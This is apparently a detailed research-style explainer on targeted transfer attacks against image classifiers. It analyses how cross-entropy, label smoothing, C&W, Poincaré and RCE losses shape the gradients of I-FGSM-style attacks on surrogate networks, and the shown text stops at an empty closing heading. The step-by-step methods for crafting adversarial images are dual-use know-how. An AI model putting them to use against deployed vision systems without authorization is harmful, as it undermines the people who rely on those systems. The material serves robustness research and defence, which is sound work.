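# Label-Smoothing Losses for Targeted Transfer Attacks on Neural Networks

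## What a targeted transfer attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. An image altered to fool one neural network often fools another with a different architecture and weights, a property called transferability. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a surrogate model, whose weights they can inspect, to compute the altered image, then presents it to a victim model that they cannot inspect. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim model gives the image a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

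Whether the target model also predicts the chosen label depends a good deal on the loss function, which the attacker minimizes on the surrogate by altering the image. Most attacks borrow their loss function from classifier training, which is also the source of label smoothing, a small change to the labels used in the loss.

### What the attacker can see, and why researchers attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, distinguished white-box attackers, who know the victim model's architecture and all its weights, from black-box attackers, who do not. They divided black-box attacks by whether the attacker can send the victim inputs and see its outputs. A transfer attack needs no such queries, so the image has to work on the first try.

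In most experiments, the attacker still knows the victim's labels, because the surrogate and the victim were both trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) also tried a harder case. They sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose training data they did not know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images they had built on a single network, 57% received labels irrelevant to the true content, but only 2% received a label close to the target.

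One reason to build such attacks is to test a model's robustness before anyone deploys it, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Transfer attacks can also expose a weakness that white-box tests miss. Some defences spoil the model's gradients, which an attacker uses to work out how each pixel affects the output, but leave the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. A white-box attack then fails because it has no usable gradient, while an image computed on another network still gets through. Designers of defences also need attacks to produce training data. The winning defence in the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues describe was a denoising network trained on adversarial images from several methods. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, add privacy as a reason, since a person could alter photographs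 so that automatic systems misread them. They concede that malicious users could apply the same methods, but judge that the help to researchers outweighs this risk.

### Why a chosen label transfers less easily

Liu and colleagues ran the first large comparison on ImageNet networks. They took 100 images that five networks all classified correctly, built adversarial versions on one network at a time (the surrogate) and tested them on the other four (the victims). The victims labeled only 5% to 39% of the untargeted images correctly, depending on the pair of networks. The surrogate assigned the chosen label to every targeted image, but the victims did so for only 0% to 4% of them. Weak perturbations cannot explain the gap, because the root mean square change was about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is more than today's standard test allows for any single pixel.

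Their geometric analysis partly explains this. For one photograph, they plotted how each network labels the surrounding images in a plane whose axes are one network's gradient and a random direction. The boundary around the correct class lay in nearly the same place for all five networks, so an image that leaves the class in one network tends to leave it in the others. Farther out, the networks disagreed about the label, and no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane. The gradients of different networks were also almost at right angles, so moving an image toward the target on the surrogate does little to move it toward the target on the victim. When Liu and colleagues built images on four networks at once, the fifth also had a region with the target label, though a much smaller one. The targeted success rate on the fifth network rose to between 11% and 46%.

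The 2017 competition showed a similar gap. The best of 91 untargeted entries scored 0.78 out of 1 against the submitted defences, and the best of 65 targeted entries scored 0.40. Even 0.40 probably overstates how well targeted attacks transfer. The team that won both tracks reported that its targeted images did not transfer at all, so it designed them to fool several commonly used networks, on which many defences were presumably based.

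Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the patterns each attack needs. An attacker who wants to cause any error can disturb patterns that are useful to a classifier but mean nothing to people. Producing a specific label on an unfamiliar network, however, probably requires an image with features of the target class that different networks all learn. As evidence, they removed the limit on the perturbation, and the resulting images began to look somewhat like the target class. Consistent with this explanation, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that targeted images transferred substantially better when they were made with surrogates trained to resist small perturbations.

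The other common explanation for poor transfer is overfitting to the surrogate, which Su, Li and colleagues (2025) measured directly in *RaPA*. They built targeted images with a common method on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and then deleted the 0.5% of its weights that mattered most to each image. Success on the surrogate fell from 98.2% to 16.0%, while deleting the least important 0.5% did not change the success rate. An image that depends on so few weights is unlikely to work on a network with different ones. Su and colleagues' remedy, which deletes weights at random during the attack, still averaged only 33.3% success when the victims were transformers, a different family of architectures.

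### Softmax, cross-entropy and label smoothing

A classifier with K classes produces K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only the differences between logits count. The label takes the form of a distribution q over the same classes. An ordinary label is one-hot, with 1 for a single class and 0 for all the rest. Cross-entropy measures how badly the probabilities fit the label:

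H(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k · log p_k

With a one-hot label, the loss reduces to a single term. In training, that term is minus the log of the correct class's probability; in a targeted attack, it is −log p_t, where t is the target class. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is p_k − q_k. For the target class this is p_t − 1, which shrinks toward zero as the attack succeeds on the surrogate. Later work attributed poor transfer to this shrinking gradient.

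Szegedy and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing to make classifiers less confident. Under a one-hot label, cross-entropy keeps falling for as long as the correct logit pulls away from the others, and it reaches its minimum at no finite value. Szegedy and colleagues expected this to cause overfitting and to make the network less able to adapt. Their remedy moves a little of the label's weight to every class:

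q′_k = (1 − s) · q_k + s/K

The smoothing parameter s sets how much of the label's weight is spread evenly over all the classes. (The original paper calls it ε, but the literature on attacks uses ε for the size of the perturbation.) With four classes and s = 0.1, the label (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025), because the labelled class keeps 0.9 and also receives a quarter of the 0.1.

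Suppose the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Ordinary cross-entropy is then 0.44 and the smoothed version is 0.59. The derivatives also change.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Derivative, one-hot label | Derivative, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (labelled) | 2 | 0.644 | −0.356 | −0.281 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
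| 4 | −1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

A negative derivative means that raising the logit lowers the loss. Smoothing weakens the push to raise the labelled class's logit. It also nearly removes the push to lower the logit of class 4, whose probability is already close to its softened label of 0.025. If that probability fell below 0.025, the derivative would become negative and the push would be to raise the logit.

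The smoothed loss can also be written as a weighted sum of two ordinary cross-entropy losses, (1 − s) · H(q, p) + s · H(u, p), where u is the uniform distribution that gives every class 1/K. The second term grows as the probabilities move away from uniform, so it penalises a logit that grows much larger than the others. On ImageNet, with K = 1,000 and s = 0.1, each wrong class receives a weight of 0.0001. Szegedy and colleagues aimed only to improve classifiers, and the technique lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. An attacker can use the same formula but keep the network's weights fixed, change the pixels, and replace the true class with the target class in the smoothed label.

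### How the attack alters the image

Nearly all the attacks that researchers use to compare losses descend from a one-step method by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead. Their method now goes by the name I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. In its targeted form it starts from the original image, x′₀ = x, and repeats

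x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip{ x′ᵢ − α · sign( ∇J(x′ᵢ, t) ) }

Here x′ᵢ is the altered image after i steps, t is the target class and J is the loss on the surrogate. The gradient ∇J has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or 0, and the step size α sets how far the value moves. The minus sign makes the step lower the loss for the target class. An untargeted attack replaces t with the true class and the minus sign with a plus, to raise the loss.

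Clip keeps each pixel value within the perturbation bound ε of its original and within the legal range of 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a value that started at 120 can end anywhere between 104 and 136, and one that started at 250 can end anywhere between 234 and 255. With a step size of α = 2, a value can move the full 16 in eight steps. The attack can continue after that because later steps can still change values within their ranges. The total number of steps is the iteration budget N.

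Three additions to this loop recur in almost every comparison of losses:

- Momentum (MI), from Dong and colleagues, keeps a running sum of past gradients and takes the sign of that sum, which steadies the direction from step to step.
- Translation invariance (TI), which Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, devised, aims at an alteration that works on shifted copies of the image too. Blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel approximates this at little cost.
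- Diverse inputs (DI), from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resizes and pads the image, with some probability, before computing each gradient.

Zhao and colleagues found that, for targeted attacks, DI alone produced substantial transfer, while TI or MI alone barely improved on the poor baseline. Combining all three worked best. They suggest that new random transformations at each step keep the gradient from fitting the surrogate too closely, whereas momentum can steady the direction of the update but not make it more accurate.

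One detail of the update matters for any argument about losses. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size: an entry of 0.5 and an entry of 0.000005 move their pixel values equally far. Momentum could in principle bring size back in, because a large gradient would outweigh small ones in the running sum. Dong and colleagues prevent this by first dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, having noticed that the scale varies between steps:

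gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

The factor μ sets how strongly past steps count. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the sum collects the directions of the gradients, not their raw values. So if a loss only multiplied the cross-entropy gradient by a thousand at every step, the attack would produce the same image, apart from rounding errors. To change the result, a loss has to change the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, and therefore its direction.

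### The usual test

Most papers use images from the 2017 competition. Its organisers collected photographs that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The 1,000 images they released for development became the "ImageNet-compatible" set, in which each image has a true label and an assigned target label. The competition varied ε between 4 and 16; later work mostly settled on 16. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had chosen that limit in 2016 because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark, still uses this set and this bound, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

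The targeted success rate is the share of the M adversarial images to which the victim f gives the assigned label:

targeted success rate = (1/M) · Σ_m 1[ f(x′_m) = t_m ]

The bracket counts 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. This measure is strict, and chance adds little to it. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to their images, none of the five networks gave the target label even once. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating adversarial images with human judges, rejected the dataset partly because some pictures carry watermarks or look modified, and partly out of concern that attackers get credit for some successes they did not cause, when a model already misclassifies the clean image. The second concern applies less to targeted attacks. Any such image counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but it counts for a targeted attack only if the wrong label happens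 to be the assigned one.

The success rate also depends on the choice of target. Zhao and colleagues varied how highly the surrogate ranked the target class on the clean image. With cross-entropy, the success rate was 89.9% when the target was the second most likely class and 25.1% when it was the least likely of the 1,000. The choice of victim has an even larger effect. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest input-transformation attack reached 80.5% on the convolutional network VGG-16 and 41.5% on a vision transformer, with the same surrogate. It reached 0.2% on a network trained on adversarial examples. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the surrogate and victim are also reported.

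Papers also differ in the denominator they use for the success rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one attack hit its target on 57.2% of images on the surrogate and on 22.8% with VGG-16 as the victim. If every image that worked on VGG-16 also worked on the surrogate, the rate under the survey's definition would be 39.9% instead of 22.8%.

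File format can also affect the score. Several studies test images with fractional pixel values, although in practice an attacker has to save a file with whole-number values. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image in a standard format such as PNG before testing it on the victim model.

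## Why cross-entropy stops improving a targeted attack

Attacks that minimise cross-entropy make most of their progress early. Zhao and colleagues used this loss to build targeted images on ResNet-50, and VGG-16 assigned the target label to 17.3% of them after 20 steps, 27.3% after 100 and 30.4% after 300. When they built the images on VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-50, the targeted success rate stayed below 1% throughout.

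The usual explanation is a vanishing gradient. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the surrogate's probability for the target class rises, and many later papers have adopted the idea. The gradient does shrink, but the standard attack discards its size at every step, so it is not obvious why the shrinking should matter.

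### How fast the gradient shrinks

The derivative with respect to the target's logit, p_t − 1, follows from writing the loss as

L = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative with respect to z_t is p_t − 1, because the first term contributes −1 and the second contributes p_t. For any other class i, only the second term depends on z_i, so the derivative is p_i. These positive derivatives add up to 1 − p_t, the magnitude of the target's derivative, so all the derivatives approach zero as p_t approaches 1.

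How quickly this happens depends on the logit margin m and on the number of classes. If the K − 1 other classes all have the same logit, then

1 − p_t = (K − 1)·e^(−m) / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−m))

| Logit margin | 1 − p_t, two classes | 1 − p_t, 1,000 classes with equal non-target logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 |

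*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two classes, where the target probability p_t is already close to 1 at a margin of 6. With 1,000 classes and equal non-target logits, p_t at that margin is only 0.29. If the margin is measured against the highest non-target logit, a real ImageNet network falls between these two cases, because most of the other logits are much lower than that one. By a margin of 20, the gradient is tiny in both cases.

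Li and colleagues found that the gradient with respect to the image, averaged over ten images, also shrank over 20 steps under cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues followed 100 images and found that the loss itself soon approached zero.

### What sets the gradient's direction

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit from a list of features φ, which the earlier layers extract from the image. Each class i has a weight vector W_i and a constant b_i, and its logit is z_i = W_i · φ + b_i. By the chain rule, and because the probabilities sum to 1,

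∂L/∂φ = Σ_i p_i W_i − W_t = −Σ_i p_i (W_t − W_i)

Weng and colleagues derived this form, and *S⁴ST*, a 2024 paper on transformations of image scale, has an equivalent one. A step that lowers the loss moves the features toward the target class's weight vector and away from the weight vector of each other class in proportion to that class's probability.

Size and direction come apart if the factor 1 − p_t is taken outside the sum:

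∂L/∂φ = −(1 − p_t) · (W_t − Σ_{i≠t} r_i W_i), where r_i = p_i / (1 − p_t)

The weight r_i is competing class i's share of the probability not assigned to the target. The weights add up to 1 and do not depend on the target's logit, since r_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j).

Suppose three classes compete with the target and their logits are 12, 10 and 8. Their shares of the non-target probability are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the direction is close to W_t minus the weight vector of the strongest competitor. If the target's logit rises from 15 to 25 while the others stay fixed, 1 − p_t falls from 0.054 to 0.0000026. The gradient becomes about 20,000 times smaller, but its direction doesn't change.

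Let M be the target's logit minus a soft maximum of the other logits, M = z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i). Cross-entropy then equals log(1 + e^(−M)), and its gradient is −(1 − p_t) times the gradient of M, where p_t is the target's probability. Lowering cross-entropy therefore raises M, but the factor 1 − p_t shrinks toward zero as M grows.

### The margin levels off

Weng and colleagues attacked 50 randomly chosen images through ResNet-50 and tracked the average logits of the target and its two strongest competitors, along with the target's average margin over the 20 strongest competitors. Under cross-entropy, all three logits and the margin rose quickly in the first few steps. The margin then levelled off at around 10. After that the logits fell together, which kept the margin roughly constant.

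They argue that this limits transfer, because an image with a larger margin on the surrogate is more likely to cross the decision boundaries of other networks. When they divided the logits by a constant before softmax, which kept the margin growing, transfer from ResNet-50 improved a great deal. This supports a link between margin and transfer, but the division also changes the direction of the gradient, so the larger margin may be partly a side effect of the change rather than the cause of the improvement.

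### A small gradient does not make a small step

Zhao and colleagues reason that the target-class probability p_t soon reaches 1, so the gradient tends to vanish and extra iterations achieve little. But their attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the factor 1 − p_t, which multiplies every pixel's entry equally, does not affect the step. At a margin of 10, the attack still moves the pixels as far per step as it did at the start.

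The ResNet-50 curves fit this explanation. The logits fell, so the image was still changing. They would have stayed constant if the attack had stalled for lack of a gradient.

Weng and colleagues find that dividing the logits by a very large number shrinks the gradient still further, yet gives success rates close to those of a loss that simply raises the target logit. They explain this by the same fact, that the update uses only the gradient's sign. But they also attribute the levelling off of the margin to vanishing gradients, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless the gradient's size affects the attack in some other way.

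Later papers still give the vanishing-gradient explanation. *S⁴ST* (2024) repeats it alongside its derivation, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists vanishing gradients among the difficulties specific to targeted attacks. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which covers attacks on recognition systems for remote-sensing images, gives vanishing gradients as a reason for replacing cross-entropy.

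The size of the gradient matters in some cases. When an attacker sums separate losses from several surrogates, a surrogate on which the margin is already large adds almost nothing to the summed gradient, so the other surrogates determine the direction of the sum. If the computer rounds a pixel's gradient to exactly zero, that pixel does not change.

### Direction

Once the gradient's size is removed, a cross-entropy attack pushes M up at full strength, however large M already is. Only the gradient's direction still matters, and there are two reasons to think that direction is a poor one for transfer.

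One weakness of cross-entropy is its narrow focus. The strongest competitor on the surrogate takes most of the weight, but it need not be the strongest competitor on the victim, so separating the target from it may not help there. A comparison by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They tested the C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which raises the target's logit relative to the highest other logit. Although its derivatives with respect to those two logits never shrink without the optional cap on the margin, it transferred consistently worse than raising the target's logit alone, and early in the attack it did worse than cross-entropy. They suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and can interfere with raising the target.

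Cross-entropy also depends only on differences between logits, so a target logit of 30 against competitors at 20 gives the same loss as 20 against 10. The loss therefore does not keep the target's own logit high, and an image can lose some of the target's features without raising the loss if the competing logits fall at least as much. This would allow the target and competing logits to fall together, as Weng and colleagues recorded, but it does not explain why they fell instead of rising.

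If the attack ignores the gradient's size, the gradient's direction also doesn't readily explain why the margin stops growing at 10. The strongest competing class may keep changing, so that each step undoes part of the previous one, but we can't tell from average logits whether that happened.

### Momentum

Momentum was central to Li and colleagues' original argument. They were concerned that, as new gradients shrink, old ones dominate the running sum. Successive perturbations then become nearly identical, and the attack can no longer correct its direction as it approaches the target. They call this "noise curing".

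The argument holds if the attack adds raw gradients. In the example with 1,000 classes, suppose the decay factor μ is 1, the value Li and colleagues used, so that old gradients keep their full weight. Judging by 1 − p_t alone, a gradient computed at a margin of 10 would count for about 1/23 as much as one computed at a margin of 0, and a gradient computed at a margin of 20 would count for about 1/500,000 as much. Pixels would therefore keep moving in the direction set by the first few steps.

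Standard momentum prevents this by dividing each gradient by its size. Li and colleagues knew this, but objected that the division gives every step equal influence whether or not its gradient was strong. They also reported that successive perturbations remained very similar in the last steps even with the rescaling, though they tested only ten images over 20 steps. Some of that similarity is expected under any loss, because with μ = 1 the twentieth gradient is only one of 20 equally sized terms in the momentum.

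The proposed remedy was a loss based on Poincaré distance, which grows steeply near the edge of a ball, so the gradient becomes larger as the image approaches the target. With diverse inputs and 20 steps, the average targeted success rate on held-out networks rose from 29.1% to 35.9%. But the algorithm printed in the paper adds new gradients without normalizing them. If the baselines used the standard rule, which does normalize them, the comparison changed both the loss and the form of momentum.

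Later tests were less favourable to the Poincaré loss. Zhao and colleagues ran it on several surrogates at once, together with a second term that pushes the image away from its true class. It averaged 56.8% success after 20 steps, against 51.6% for cross-entropy, but after 100 steps it was behind, at 84.4% against 87.7%. In a harder test, with surrogates unlike the victim, it sometimes did worst of all the losses. They blamed the growing gradient for making the steps too large, but this cannot be right for the update they describe, which fixes the step size at 2. Weng and colleagues found that the margin under this loss also levelled off, only slightly later than under cross-entropy, so a growing gradient did not prevent the plateau. This evidence is imperfect because the Poincaré loss first divides the logits by their norm, and the margin may level off for that reason instead.

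Momentum could still explain the plateau in any attack that skips the division. It could even explain why the margin settles at a particular value. If the margin fell, new gradients would grow and push it back up, and if it rose, they would shrink and lose their influence. Zhao and colleagues give the formula with the division. Weng and colleagues built on Zhao's code but print only the plain sign update, so we can't tell from their paper which form of momentum produced the plateau.

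### Rounding error

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, studied how limited numerical precision affects attacks that use cross-entropy. If the gap between the two largest logits is wide enough, every exponential except the largest underflows, so the computer stores it as zero. This happens at gaps above about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. If the class named in the loss also has the largest logit, the whole gradient is then exactly zero, and even an attack that uses only the gradient's sign stops.

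This has happened with one defended network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, where the gaps were in the thousands. An untargeted white-box attack with cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 79.1%, while the same attack with rescaled logits cut it to 40.1%. But the margins that Weng and colleagues measured levelled off near 10, below even the 16-bit threshold.

Even when the gradient doesn't underflow, rounding can distort it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how large this distortion can be in four cases in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They multiply all the logits by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits and t is a number to be chosen. The relative error is at most a fixed machine error divided by the size of the relevant part of the gradient. That size is proportional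 to a coefficient that depends on t, so the best t maximizes that coefficient. In the table, p_max is the largest probability after scaling.

| Attack | State of the image | Coefficient | Best choice of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Still classified correctly | c(1 − p_max) | An intermediate value |
| Untargeted | Already misclassified | c · p_max | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted | Target not yet the top class | c(p_max − p_t) | As large as underflow allows |
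| Targeted | Target already the top class | c(1 − p_max) | An intermediate value |

Most steps of a transfer attack fall under the last case, because the surrogate usually assigns the target label early on. The best t is then about 1.3 with two classes, and about 5.4 with 1,000 classes and equal non-target logits. The gap passed to softmax stays at that size however large the actual logit gap becomes. Yu and colleagues recompute t before each step and call the resulting loss T-MIFPE. While the target is still behind, their rule instead sharpens the probabilities, which concentrates the gradient on the top competitor. That may be a poor choice for transfer, given how the C&W loss performed.

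They acknowledge that their experiments cover only untargeted white-box attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, 100 attack steps lowered accuracy to 67.96% with cross-entropy and 65.95% with T-MIFPE. A collection of attacks using at least 4,900 steps lowered it to 65.87%. Yu and Xu's earlier version, which sets t = 1, reached 65.96%, so the new theory barely improved the result on that network.

Rounding is unlikely to cause the plateau at a margin of 10. Yu and colleagues put the machine error at 2^−23 for 32-bit arithmetic. The relative error at that margin, ignoring the part of the gradient that does not depend on t, is at most about 0.3% with one competitor and far less with 999 equal competitors. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the machine error is 2^−10, rounding could be a serious problem.

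Yu and Xu also tested this more directly by repeating an attack in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic on a network whose gaps stayed below 10. The network's measured accuracy barely changed. If rounding had been the main obstacle, 64-bit arithmetic should have removed most of it. They conclude only that higher precision is not a practical fix, but the result also counts against their explanation.

Rescaling may also help by changing the gradient's direction. Multiplying the competing logits 12, 10 and 8 by 0.2 changes their shares from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the attack no longer works mainly against one class. In another experiment, Yu and Xu varied how many of the ten logits contributed to the gradient, and the attack grew stronger as they included more. They read this as a warning against losses that discard logits, but it also fits the view that cross-entropy concentrates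 on too few competing classes. Running a targeted attack in 64-bit arithmetic with unscaled logits would help separate the two effects, since it reduces rounding error without changing the classes' shares.

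## What label smoothing does to the attack's loss

Smoothing the target label changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient as well as its size, so it can change the image that an attack produces. A positive smoothing parameter s limits how far the target's logit can rise above the others, while a negative s keeps widening the gap for as long as the attack runs. Both results follow from a short calculation, but there is much less experimental evidence, because researchers have mostly smoothed labels when training models and rarely when attacking them.

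### Smoothing adds a multiple of the target's lead

In a targeted attack, the smoothed label gives the target class t a weight of 1 − s + s/K and every other class a weight of s/K. The log of each probability is log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and the weights add up to 1, so the loss is

L_s = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − (1 − s) · z_t − s · z̄

where z̄ is the mean of all K logits. Ordinary cross-entropy is log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_t. Separating it out leaves

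L_s = CE + s · (z_t − z̄)

This identity holds exactly for any logits and any s. *MaxSup* (2025), a paper on training classifiers, proves the same identity with the correct class in place of the target, and interprets the added term as a penalty on the gap between that class's logit and the mean logit. The penalty soon outweighs cross-entropy. If the target's logit is 20 and the mean is 0, smoothing with s = 0.1 adds 2 to the loss, while cross-entropy itself may be below 0.001.

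On typical ImageNet networks, the mean logit is almost constant. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, found that the 1,000 logits of ResNet-50 add up to about 0.01 on average, although their absolute values add up to about 1,800. The sum stayed close to zero on attacked images too. They tentatively suggest that this is because the derivatives of cross-entropy cancel out over the classes, so training doesn't push the sum up or down. When they altered the training loss so that the derivatives no longer cancelled, the sum drifted without limit. Because the mean logit is almost constant, the term that smoothing adds to the attack's loss is close to s · z_t, so positive smoothing penalises the target's own logit and negative smoothing rewards it.

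The two-class case shows the shape of the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites label smoothing as cross-entropy plus a convex penalty on the logits. In terms of s and the logit margin m, its formula becomes

L_s = (1 − s) · CE + (s/2) · log(2 + 2 cosh m)

The second term is smallest when the two logits are equal and grows at the same rate whichever class is ahead. Cross-entropy falls as the target's margin grows, so for s between 0 and 1 the loss is smallest at a finite positive margin.

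When s is negative, the label is no longer a probability distribution. With four classes and s = −0.1, the label (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1.075, −0.025, −0.025, −0.025). The loss is still well defined. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) trained classifiers with such labels to make them harder to attack by model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data.

### Positive smoothing caps the margin

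The derivative of the smoothed loss is p_t − (1 − s + s/K) for the target's logit and p_i − s/K for each other logit. For s between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when all of these are zero, which happens only when the surrogate's probabilities match the smoothed label exactly. All the other classes then have the same logit, and the target's margin over each of them is

m* = ln[(1 − s + s/K) / (s/K)] = ln(1 + K(1 − s)/s)

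| s | m*, K = 1,000 | Target's probability at m*, K = 1,000 | m*, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 0.990 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.900 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.501 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

Even s = 0.01 caps the margin at 11.5. Because the formula is logarithmic, raising s to 0.5 lowers the cap only to 6.9.

Once the margin passes the cap, lowering the loss shrinks the margin. Suppose s = 0.1, the other 999 logits are equal and the margin has reached 12. The surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.994, which is higher than the label's 0.900. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is +0.094, so a step that lowers the loss also lowers that logit. For each of the other classes the derivative is about −0.00009, so the same step raises their logits.

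These numbers are small, but the attack uses only their signs, so pixels still move a full step in the reverse direction. The attack will probably oscillate around the cap rather than settle there, and more iterations will not widen the margin for long.

The reversal can come much earlier when the competing logits are unequal, as they are on a real network. With the other logits held fixed, the loss's derivative with respect to the target's logit changes sign when p_t reaches 1 − s + s/K, which is 0.900 for s = 0.1. If a single competitor holds nearly all the remaining probability, p_t reaches this value when the target's logit is only 2.2 above the competitor's. Weng and colleagues report that p_t is approximately 1 when the margin levels off under cross-entropy, so smoothing with s = 0.1 would have reversed the derivative's sign before that point.

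An example with 1,000 classes shows the effect on the competitors' logits. The target's logit is 20, one competitor's is 12 and the other 998 are 0. The table gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. A positive value means that the attack pushes that logit down.

| Class | Logit | s = 0.1 | s = 0 | s = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 | 0.0996 | −0.00034 | −0.1002 |
| Strongest competitor | 12 | 0.00024 | 0.00034 | 0.00044 |
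| Each of the other 998 | 0 | −0.0001 | 0.000000002 | 0.0001 |

Cross-entropy raises the target class's score and lowers almost only that of its strongest competitor. Positive smoothing lowers both scores and raises those of the 998 weaker classes. Negative smoothing raises the target's score and lowers all the others. It pushes each weaker class down about a quarter as hard as the strongest competitor, but the 998 together receive more than 99% of the total downward push.

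### Negative smoothing keeps raising the target

The gradient with respect to the surrogate's features φ shows how the direction changes during an attack. W_i is again class i's weight vector and r_i its share of the non-target probability. Let W̄ be the average of all K weight vectors. Then

∂L_s/∂φ = −(1 − p_t) · (W_t − Σ_{i≠t} r_i W_i) + s · (W_t − W̄)

As p_t approaches 1, the first term vanishes and only the second remains. If s is negative, a step that lowers the loss then moves the features along W_t − W̄, toward the target's weight vector and away from the average class. A positive s reverses this direction.

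The gradient's size has no effect on the standard attack unless rounding error interferes or the attacker sums losses from several surrogates. Outside those cases, negative smoothing must help by changing the gradient's direction rather than by keeping it from vanishing.

The coefficients of the two terms are equal when 1 − p_t = |s|, which means p_t = 0.9 for s = −0.1 and p_t = 0.99 for s = −0.01. Below that value of p_t, the attack behaves much like ordinary cross-entropy and concentrates on the strongest competitors. Above it, the attack increasingly works against the average class. Even if s is negative and very small, the smoothing term eventually dominates if p_t gets close enough to 1. Attacks with s = −0.01 and s = −0.1 should therefore follow almost the same direction late in a long run and differ mainly in the early steps.

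The logits of typical ImageNet networks add up to nearly zero on every image, so W̄ has little effect and the limiting direction is close to W_t. W_t is also the direction of a loss that only raises the target's logit. The smoothed loss has no minimum when s is negative, so the margin can grow until the perturbation bound or the network limits it.

At the extreme, the cross-entropy term becomes negligible. Dividing L_s by |s| and letting s go to minus infinity leaves z̄ − z_t. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed this loss on other grounds, under the name relative cross-entropy (RCE). They defined it as the cross-entropy for one class minus the average of the cross-entropies for all classes:

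RCE = CE_t − (1/K) Σ_k CE_k = z̄ − z_t

The log-sum terms in RCE cancel, so its derivatives with respect to the logits are constant, at 1/K − 1 for the target class and 1/K for every other class. For every s, L_s = CE − s · RCE. Negative smoothing with s = −0.1 therefore adds a tenth of RCE to cross-entropy, and positive smoothing subtracts s · RCE.

Zhang and colleagues developed RCE by studying the geometry of the logits. Cross-entropy and the C&W loss push in directions that depend on which competing class is closest, so they tend to move an image across the nearest boundary. RCE pushes along the same line in logit space wherever the image is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes RCE slower in the first few iterations. A moderate negative s might avoid the slow start, because the loss begins close to cross-entropy and turns into RCE later.

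### Would a cap help transfer or hurt it?

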